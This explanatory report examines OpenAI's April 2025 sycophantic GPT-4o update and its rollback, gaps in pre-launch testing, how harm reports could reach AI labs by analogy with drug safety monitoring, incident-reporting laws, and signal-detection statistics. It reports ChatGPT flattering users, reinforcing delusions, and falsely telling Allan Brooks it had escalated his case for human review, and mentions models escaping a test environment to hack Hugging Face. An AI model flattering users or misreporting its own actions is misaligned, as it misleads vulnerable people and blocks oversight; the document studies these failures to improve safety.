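By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Altman wrote that day that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*). Late that night, the company edited the system prompt as a stopgap. Willison compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".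 OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem, as many people had assumed it did. The flattery came from training, which a new system prompt can only partly counteract.

On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. It took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Paying users got the old version back last, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Everyone had it by late Tuesday. HH had been the default for about four days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

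### How harmless changes can add up

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

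An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each response on two signals, a primary one and user ratings. An honest response gets 8 from the primary signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the honest response scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3, so training favours honesty. Now suppose that three changes each, in effect, move another 10% of the weight to user ratings. Any one of them alone leaves the honest response ahead, 7.4 to 6.6. With all three, the flattering response scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

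The post-mortem does not include the weights, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The explanation fits what Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard from inside the company, where teams examining HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

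### What each check measured

HH was also tested as a complete model, so the separate testing of its components is only part of the explanation. The other part is what the checks were designed to find.

| Check | What it measured | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no pre-launch test |
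| Safety evaluations | Mostly help given to malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Harm to an ordinary user from praise and agreement |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Whether the responses that users liked were good for them |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | How often it flattered people, and who might be harmed |
| Investigations team | Fraud, influence operations and child exploitation material | Self-harm and psychological distress |

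The A/B test was misleading about this harm because its metrics could improve as the harm increased. Someone who is becoming delusional and talks to the chatbot for hours every day counts as a loyal user. The people who emailed Altman in March would presumably have given their conversations a thumbs-up. A larger A/B test with the same metrics would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

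The lack of an offline test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler asks whether a sycophancy test would have stopped HH. HH's flattery was so blatant that even a crude test would probably have detected it, but a milder version might have passed. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, found that 94% of the failures its graders cited across eight recent models came after the first reply. A test that scores only the first reply would miss most of them.

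### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released on March 27. After the rollback, it described GG's responses as "more balanced". GG was less sycophantic than HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was still too sycophantic. Altman's complaint about the "last couple" of updates covered both versions. OpenAI still kept GG because it didn't want to lose the March update's gains in maths, science and coding.

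OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives some idea of how much flattery remained. In August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, OpenAI compared the two on a fixed set of messages. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Even with the edited system prompt, GPT-4o was still about three to four times as sycophantic as its successor. The comparison may favour GPT-5 somewhat, because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training it.

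GG, the restored version, was the default for about 130 days, counting the weeks before and after HH. OpenAI's release notes list no retraining of GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5. If each version had doubled the severe harm in the running example, HH would have injured about 400 additional people in its four days and GG about 13,000 in its 130 days. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why GG, which was in use for much longer, matters more than the version that caused the outcry.

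OpenAI withdrew HH quickly after users complained, because almost anyone could notice its flattery within a few messages. The severe harm developed more slowly and affected far fewer people. For some, the effects lasted weeks or months, and people who believed the chatbot's praise had little reason to complain about it. Once the tone was tolerable, most of the public pressure disappeared, but the conversations that had prompted the March emails could continue.

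Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH was released to the public. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged Raine from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

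The cases journalists found can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many they missed or how many of the people involved would have had a crisis anyway. Dividing 50 cases by 500 million weekly users gives a reassuring 1 in 10 million, but that figure isn't reliable for the same reasons. Not all the cases were tied to HH, and working out which version contributed to a particular crisis is hard. Still, the cases show that serious trouble was occurring around the product when its owner was not yet looking for it.

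### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, OpenAI promised more testing by users before release, broader evaluations and a choice of personalities. It made more specific commitments in its May 2 post-mortem. OpenAI would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let users opt in to an "alpha" phase, and improve its offline and A/B tests. It would also better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec and tell users about even subtle updates, including their known limitations.

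OpenAI has done the most work on testing. It published its first sycophancy results with GPT-5. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it added evaluations for updates that affect people in distress. It also began searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and later used this to estimate how common such conversations were. The deployment simulations described above followed in 2026.

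The A/B tests have changed too. For GPT-5.5 Instant, released in 2026, OpenAI reviewed safety during its online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. This improves on the 2025 test, but a small experiment can only rule out fairly common problems. In a test on 1% of traffic, the doubling in the running example would add only one case a day.

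The promise to block launches over behaviour is harder for outsiders to verify. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. That is a stricter test than any HH faced. However, OpenAI presents it as protection against harmful cyber actions, and a model could pass it and still be too flattering.

OpenAI has also reversed an update without waiting for a public outcry. On June 6, 2025, it announced the rollback of a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, that it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. It rolled the update back because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This is much closer to how drug safety monitoring is supposed to work. But it depended on having a classifier that already detected the relevant content, and in April OpenAI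 was not using one to detect distress.

OpenAI's communication about updates has improved, but unevenly. Its release notes now mention fairly small changes, such as an edit to the system prompt in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. But on January 10, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two settings and unintentionally reduced it at a third. It disclosed these changes 25 days later, in a note dated February 4, the day it fixed the mistake. Notes from June 2025 on a voice update and the o3-pro model list limitations, but later notes on incremental updates to ChatGPT's models generally don't, despite OpenAI's promise.

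There is little public evidence on the remaining process changes. The release notes through November 2026 describe no opt-in alpha test of a ChatGPT update, though OpenAI could have run one without listing it there. Outsiders also can't tell whether a team that thinks an update feels off now has more influence over whether it launches. Commercial pressure on that decision continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

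OpenAI delivered the choice of personalities and has revised the Model Spec several times, adding guidance in October 2025 on responding to delusions and mania without reinforcing them. Getting models to follow such guidance is still difficult. *FIGS* tested GPT-6 Astra on 390 scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy, and the model failed 27.4% of them. Instructing the model in its system prompt to prioritise accuracy cut this to 3.1%, but raised its failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% on 110 other scenarios, which test whether a model can give validation where it is deserved. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. On October 29, 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for free users to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

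## How do reports of harm reach someone who can act on them?

The March 2025 emails reached OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, but the company still couldn't tell what they meant. Drug companies get similar messages every day and handle them by a fixed procedure, most of which the law requires.

### A drug report from start to finish

If a man in the United States phones a drug company because his wife's liver failed three weeks after she started its new migraine pill, the company must treat the call as a safety report. This applies even if he isn't sure that the pill is to blame and the person who answers works in customer service. In 1962, Congress first required manufacturers to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025).

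The company's safety staff check for an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. "Identifiable" only means that there is reason to believe a real person exists, so the wife's age or initials is enough. The husband doesn't need a diagnosis, medical records or proof that the pill caused the injury. Once the staff have all four elements, the report is valid and the company's deadline starts to run.

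Next, the staff translate his words into standard terms from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that drug regulators share. "Her liver packed up" and "liver failure" both become "hepatic failure", so a computer can count them together.

The staff then decide whether the event is serious. This depends on the outcome rather than how bad the symptoms feel, so a severe headache is usually not serious. Besides death, hospital admission and the other outcomes listed earlier, the US definition includes events that needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The staff also check whether the drug's label already mentions liver failure. If the event is both serious and missing from the label, the company has 15 calendar days to report it to the FDA, and another 15 to report any important new information it learns about the case. Other reports can wait for a periodic summary, which is due every three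 months for the first three years and yearly after that.

The wife's doctor may also report the case directly, through an FDA programme called MedWatch. In the US, manufacturers must report, but doctors and patients can choose whether to. The FDA then has two reports of one liver failure, possibly with different dates and different spellings of the drug's name. Its staff look for duplicates by comparing age, sex, dates, drug and event. If they miss one, they count the same patient twice, which matters a great deal when only five cases support the suspicion.

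### Missing reports and sudden surges

Most harms are never reported to this system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports received with the reactions researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. Doctors may be too busy to report a reaction, may not suspect the drug, or may assume someone else has already reported the problem.

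If the reporting rate stays constant, a lab can still detect an increase in harm, but a change in the rate can look like a change in harm. In the running example, a lab that received reports of 6% of cases would get about 6 reports a day under version A and 12 under version B, so the doubling would still be visible. If the lab kept version A and a newspaper story made people twice as likely to report, it would also get about 12 reports a day, even though there were no additional injuries.

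New Zealand had an extreme case of this after 2007, when the maker of a thyroid drug called Eltroxin changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance but not the active ingredient. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009), in *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare*, found that the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. The same group later showed that after television coverage, reports increased most for the symptoms the programmes had mentioned. Some patients may well have reacted badly to the new tablets, but the increase in reports could not show how many.

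New products can also attract more reports because they are new. In 1984, the British researcher J. C. P. Weber noticed that reports about anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of their second year on sale and then fell. Hoffman and colleagues (2014) looked for this "Weber effect" in US reports on 62 newer drugs and found that most didn't follow the pattern. Still, a model version may be replaced within months, so nearly all the reports about it would come from the period when people are paying most attention to what has changed. If a lab compares complaints from B's first week with complaints from A's last week, part of the difference would come from this extra attention.

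### The Allan Brooks case

An AI user can try to report a severe harm in several places, but none of them works like the drug company's phone line. Two of them were tried by Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over nearly a month in May 2025 that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical vulnerabilities in the internet. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed the conversations, which ran to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

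When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had triggered another manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, ChatGPT told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

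None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not send a conversation for human review or see whether an automatic system had flagged one. A user who believed the answer would have had no reason to report the problem elsewhere, so the false reassurance could have prevented a report. Adler describes another distressed user whom ChatGPT misled. The man, who died in a confrontation with police that April, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

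Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described a "severe psychological impact", offered the transcripts and warned that other users might be harmed. After an automated exchange, he received a personal reply about how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote again, asking for his report to go to the safety or legal team. The next reply explained that chatbots can make things up, and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but got no further.

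By drug safety standards, Brooks's first email was a valid report. It identified an affected person (Brooks, who was also the reporter), a product and an adverse event, and it came with far better evidence than most drug reports do. Adler sympathises with OpenAI over the volume of messages it receives and the cost of answering them well. But drug companies train the staff who answer their phones to recognise a possible adverse event and pass it on, without needing them all to understand liver disease. A support team could learn to do the same.

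The thumbs-down button was a poor substitute because it records that a user disliked one reply, while Brooks was complaining about a month of conversations and what they had done to him. The button also isn't available to a user's relatives.

### Databases, social media and courts

People can also report harms to public incident databases. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD runs a monitor that collects AI-related headlines from around the world. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that these collections consist mostly of news events involving any AI system. One entry, for example, describes police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software, but not how a particular version of that software behaved. These databases can record individual cases, such as a deleted company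 database or a suicide, but they can't show that a harm has gone from one in a million conversations to two, because journalists decide which cases get in and nobody records how many conversations took place.

Social media worked surprisingly well for reporting ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on X provided a crude count of complaints, which made it obvious that the flattery affected many kinds of users. The funny examples also helped. At around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives with "spiritual delusions" that had developed over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those threads led to magazine articles but not to a rollback. Dai and colleagues speculate that separate personal stories put less pressure on a company than a visible mass of similar complaints, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix.

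In other work, some of the same researchers found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on Reddit's ChatGPT forum increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone could have spotted the increase almost as it happened. But posts can't show how common such use was or whether the new model caused the increase, and people posting about companionship are not necessarily reporting harm.

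Lawsuits produce much more detailed evidence, because families and their lawyers may have complete transcripts and can demand internal documents. But lawsuits are slow. Adam Raine's parents sued about four months after his death, and by then OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o. A lawsuit also needs a family that knows about the conversations and is willing to make them public, so the cases that reach court are a tiny and unusual sample.

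### From complaints to evidence

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a system that would continuously collect reports about one AI product, combine them, and act when they reveal a pattern. They contrast two US systems to explain why combining the reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks to the banks, which must respond, so individual customers get answers. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in the same data. VAERS, the US system for reports of possible vaccine injuries, is meant to find such trends, and its staff look for events that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine.

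OpenAI's support team treated Brooks's email as an individual customer's problem but did not solve it, and he saw no sign that anyone had added it to a count of reports.

The most important choice in designing a better reporting system is probably who runs it. A lab knows when it released each update, can look up the conversations and can order a rollback, but it can also ignore the reports or keep the results to itself. A regulator or charity is more independent, but it sees little beyond what people send in and can't change the model. Outside projects also run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, which no longer exists. A hospital or other business customer is somewhere in between, since it can change how its own staff use a product and put pressure on the supplier.

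The arrangement used for drugs seems best for chatbot updates too. The lab should receive reports, because only the lab can match them to a version, and it should have to send the serious ones to a regulator that also accepts reports directly from the public. This will create some duplicates, but they are worth accepting because the regulator can then check whether the lab is passing on everything it should.

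Relatives and doctors need to be able to report harm too, because a system open only to users will miss those who are dead, in hospital or still convinced that the chatbot is right. The form should also accept an account of what happened over several weeks. A button next to every reply would bring in many more reports than a hard-to-find form on a help page, but the reports would come from different people and concern different problems. Changing the button halfway through a rollout could therefore cause a surge in reports that had nothing to do with the model.

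The organisers also have to decide what the reports should trigger. They might watch for one harm chosen in advance, with a strict statistical test, or group free-text reports by topic and have people read the groups that are growing. The first option gives stronger evidence, but only the second can find a harm that nobody expected. Either option should include recording some basic facts about each person, as a vaccine example from Dai and colleagues suggests. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed that myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, seemed too common. Later analysis of VAERS reports indicated that the higher risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have identified this group sooner if they had broken the VAERS reports down by demographic group from the start.

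Gailmard and colleagues worry more that broad criteria can leave the agency with too many trivial or inconsistent reports. They recommend starting with compulsory reports of a few clearly defined, severe events and keeping all other reporting voluntary. This is compatible with what Dai and colleagues want, provided the agency takes the voluntary reports seriously. If it doesn't, it will discover only the harms that fit its definition of a severe event.

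Labs also have an incentive not to record harms, because a careful record of a suicide report may become evidence for the family's lawyers. Aviation has a similar problem, so pilots who report near misses to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, get some immunity from penalties such as licence suspension. US drug rules provide more limited protection, stating that submitting a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. A similar rule for AI labs would remove one reason to avoid keeping records, while still allowing the family to sue.

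### A model case report

No standard form exists for reporting AI harms, but the one for reporting drug harms is a good place to start. The table below shows what a useful report might contain, using an invented case.

| Field | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The user's sister | Reporter |
| Person harmed | Man aged 34, no known history of psychosis | Reporter or doctor |
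| Outcome | Admitted to hospital with psychosis on March 28 | Reporter, confirmed by the hospital if possible |
| Dates of use | Daily since January, several hours a day from March 5 | Reporter roughly, lab exactly |
| Model version | A until March 3, then B | Lab |
| System prompt | The lab's prompt on each date, plus the user's own custom instructions | Lab |
| Memory state | Memory on, with a copy of what it contained on March 28 | Lab |
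| Tools and safeguards | Web search on, no routing to a safer model | Lab |
| Transcript | All conversations from February 1 to March 28 | User or lab |
| Model behaviour | Agreed that he had been chosen for a secret mission | Trained reviewer |
| Other possible causes | Lost his job in February, was sleeping badly | Reporter or doctor |
| Consent | Lab may investigate and send a summary to a regulator, but may not train on the transcript | User |

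The sister could fill in perhaps half of this, but the lab should not reject her report for that reason. A person, a reporter, a product and an event should be enough to open a case, as they are for a drug. She shouldn't have to know the model version. If she can give an email address or another way to find the account, the lab can look up which version, system prompt and safeguards were in use on each date.

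The lab should save the relevant records as soon as it opens a case, because the chatbot's memory can change every day. If the man clears it after leaving hospital, the lab may never be able to reconstruct what information the model had about him in March. The transcript should also start well before the update. If the model was already encouraging the delusion in February, version B did not start the delusion, though it might still have made it worse.

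Someone also has to code the report. MedDRA has terms for the outcome, such as psychotic disorder or completed suicide, but not for what the model did. Behaviors such as "endorsed a delusion", "discouraged contact with family" and "ran a destructive command" would need their own dictionary, ideally one that all labs shared. Otherwise one lab might code a behavior as "emotional reliance" while another coded the same behavior as "companionship", and nobody could compare their counts.

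#### What privacy allows

A drug report can be useful with just the patient's initials, age and a page of medical details. A chat transcript may contain months of someone's private life, and details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to share them. Removing names doesn't help much when the events described would still identify the person.

The sister's report raises a further difficulty because the account isn't hers. The lab may be able to examine the conversations for safety purposes under its privacy policy, but it should not tell her what they contain, or perhaps even confirm that the account exists. If her brother recovers, the lab can ask him. If he has died, what it can tell her depends on local law and on who controls his estate. Some records will already be gone. ChatGPT's temporary chats, for example, normally disappear after 30 days, and a family may take much longer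 to connect an illness with a chatbot.

US privacy law lets doctors tell the FDA or a manufacturer about a suspected drug reaction without the patient's permission. That exception covers products the FDA regulates, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one. A psychiatrist who suspects that a chatbot worsened a patient's delusion would therefore generally need the patient's permission to send a report that identifies the patient to the lab that developed it.

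A lab can still count reports despite these limits. It can keep the transcript, have a trained employee extract the coded fields, and send only those to a regulator. The form should ask for separate consent for investigation, sharing, publication and training, since many people would agree to investigation but not to training. Even without consent to read the transcript, the model version, the dates and the reported outcome are worth recording. Such a case is weak evidence about what caused the harm, as are many drug reports.

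### What the law requires

As of December 2026, developers of the most advanced models have legal duties to report some incidents, but these duties differ greatly between the European Union and the United States.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. It also adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of incidents to report, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how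 it behaves).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
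- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is defined as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade its developer's or user's control.

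The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but shortens the main deadline to 72 hours. The act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares New York's limit with the deadlines in California and Europe, which vary with severity.

| Law | Main deadline | Shorter deadlines | Who receives the report |
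|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police |
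| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours, as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California also accepts reports from the public, through a portal linked from the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The form must have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require a field for the model version. The reports are exempt from public records requests,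 and the office will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

### Would an increase in suicides count?

Suppose every severe harm in the running example is a suicide, so version B leads to 100 additional deaths a day. This is far worse than anything known to have followed a real update. Would the lab have to tell anyone?

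California's law, SB 53, would almost certainly not require the developer to report these deaths. Nobody has stolen the model's weights. The deaths pass 50 on the first day, but they happen in separate conversations, not in a single incident, and they don't involve a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. The separate trigger for loss of control has no minimum number of deaths, but it probably doesn't apply either. A model that agrees too readily because its training rewarded agreement is doing roughly what the developer trained it to do, and the developer can still withdraw it. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", though, so one could argue that a model which encourages suicide qualifies. The deception trigger covers misleading the developer, and in the Brooks case, for example, ChatGPT misled the user. The 24-hour duty applies only to something that already counts as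 a critical safety incident. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline, but it almost certainly wouldn't require a report either.

An increase in psychosis is even further from the triggers, because psychosis is not in itself a bodily injury.

The EU rules come much closer. A single suicide could be a serious incident if the model contributed to it, even indirectly. The Code gives the lab 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, which includes mental health, so a psychotic episode that put someone in hospital could qualify. But the lab would have to know about the case and have reason to think the model was involved. If it knew only that suicidal conversations had doubled, it could argue that it had no incident to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* calls the scope of the duty legally uncertain and suggests that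 this may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service.

Under European drug safety guidance, a company must notify regulators within three working days if it identifies a safety problem likely to have a major effect on a drug's balance of benefits and risks. The evidence can be a pattern in the data, even if no single case proves there is a problem. None of the AI laws described here has a clear equivalent to this duty, although a pattern is mainly what a lab would see after a bad update.

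Another California law, SB 243, is more relevant. Signed in October 2025, it will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. That number is useful, but it doesn't measure injuries. It could rise because more users were in danger or because the chatbot had become better at recognising danger, and an annual total can't show which update was responsible.

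California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look for harm has nothing to report. A drug company has less room to avoid knowing about harm, because a call to any of its employees can start its deadline.

SB 53 has already failed to cover a harm much closer to its intended subject. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, blames the decision to replace an earlier, broader bill, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack, and it later asked California for a stronger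 law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

On November 18, California published recommendations that include more incident reporting. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them mainly as a response to escaped models and to AI that designs its own successors. The recommendations are not yet law, and a broader reporting duty written with those dangers in mind could still leave out cases in which a user becomes psychotic.

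### OpenAI's own procedure

A lab can investigate more incidents than the law requires it to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) listed no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI has since described its procedure in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules.

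Under the framework, OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, regulators, journalists or users, including through support tickets and external reporting forms. Staff judge whether it is a safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the appropriate teams. Investigators look for the root cause and the extent of the harm. The company then determines whether it must notify an authority and, if so, reports by the legal deadline. The framework sets no deadlines of its own for reading a complaint, opening a case or finishing an investigation.

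In principle, this would have given Brooks's emails a route to the right people. Much depends on the criteria, which are in a separate document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI describes the plan as broader than its legal duties, so it may well cover suicides and psychosis, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this in the framework. The framework itself covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass casualties, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, so a chatbot that gradually convinces one man that he has a secret mission doesn't obviously fit.

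The framework's rules on updates have a similar gap. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to revise its risk report if it has reason to think that the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, such as after a serious incident or new training that materially changes what the model can do. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. An update like the one in April 2025, which changed the model's manner much more than its abilities, might not lead to a new report until someone had linked it to a serious injury. To make that link, OpenAI would need a support worker to recognise an email like Brooks's as a possible adverse event and send it on.

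## How is a warning picked out of thousands of reports?

Suppose support workers do forward such emails, and the lab in the running example has collected 6,400 reports of suspected harm. Of these, 42 are complaints that the chatbot reinforced a person's delusions, and 12 of those 42 concern version B. An employee reading the reports as they arrived might not notice these 12, and it isn't obvious whether 12 is a lot. Drug regulators have the same problem with far more reports. Europe's central database received nearly 1.8 million in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

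Regulators usually start with disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. This method needs only the reports, which is useful because regulators rarely know exactly how many people took a drug.

### The two-by-two table

The analyst sorts every report by product and by complaint:

| | Reinforced delusions | Other complaints | All reports |
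|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Other versions | 30 | 5,970 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = (12 ÷ 400) ÷ (30 ÷ 6,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the delusion reports by the other complaints instead of by all reports:

ROR = (12 ÷ 388) ÷ (30 ÷ 5,970) = 6.2

The two are always close when the complaint is a small share of the reports.

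In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed minimum criteria that many analysts still use. A drug and a reaction deserve a closer look if there are at least 3 reports, the PRR is at least 2 and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from what we'd expect if the complaint had nothing to do with the product. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5% of the time. The delusion reports have a chi-squared of about 32 and easily meet all three criteria.

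For the ROR, analysts usually look at the 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* of a dangerous reaction to psychiatric drugs gives the standard formula:

ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/12 + 1/388 + 1/30 + 1/5,970)

Converting back from logarithms gives a range from 3.1 to 12.1. The pair counts as a possible signal because the lower end is above 1. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/12 and 1/30, so another thousand complaints about other subjects would barely narrow the range.

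A lab that tracked 300 kinds of complaint across 10 versions would calculate 3,000 such ratios, and up to 75 of them could have a lower end above 1 by chance even if the versions were identical. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* (2026) applies the criteria from 2001 but adds the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an analyst flags.

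### Why small counts mislead

Now suppose that B has three reports of deleting someone's files, and all the other versions together have three. The PRR is 15 and chi-squared is about 13. This complaint also meets the criteria, and its ratio looks much more alarming than the one for delusions. But it depends on so few reports that if one of the three about B turns out to be a duplicate, the PRR falls to 10 and the complaint no longer has enough reports to qualify.

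Real databases contain much more extreme ratios. *Safety assessment of Osilodrostat*, an analysis of reports about a drug that lowers the hormone cortisol, gives an ROR of 3,352 for a deficiency of another group of hormones, based on three reports and with a confidence interval of 955 to 11,767. Adrenal insufficiency has an ROR of only 100, but it has 63 reports and a much narrower interval, from 78 to 129. An analyst who started with the highest ratios would therefore see some of the weakest evidence first.

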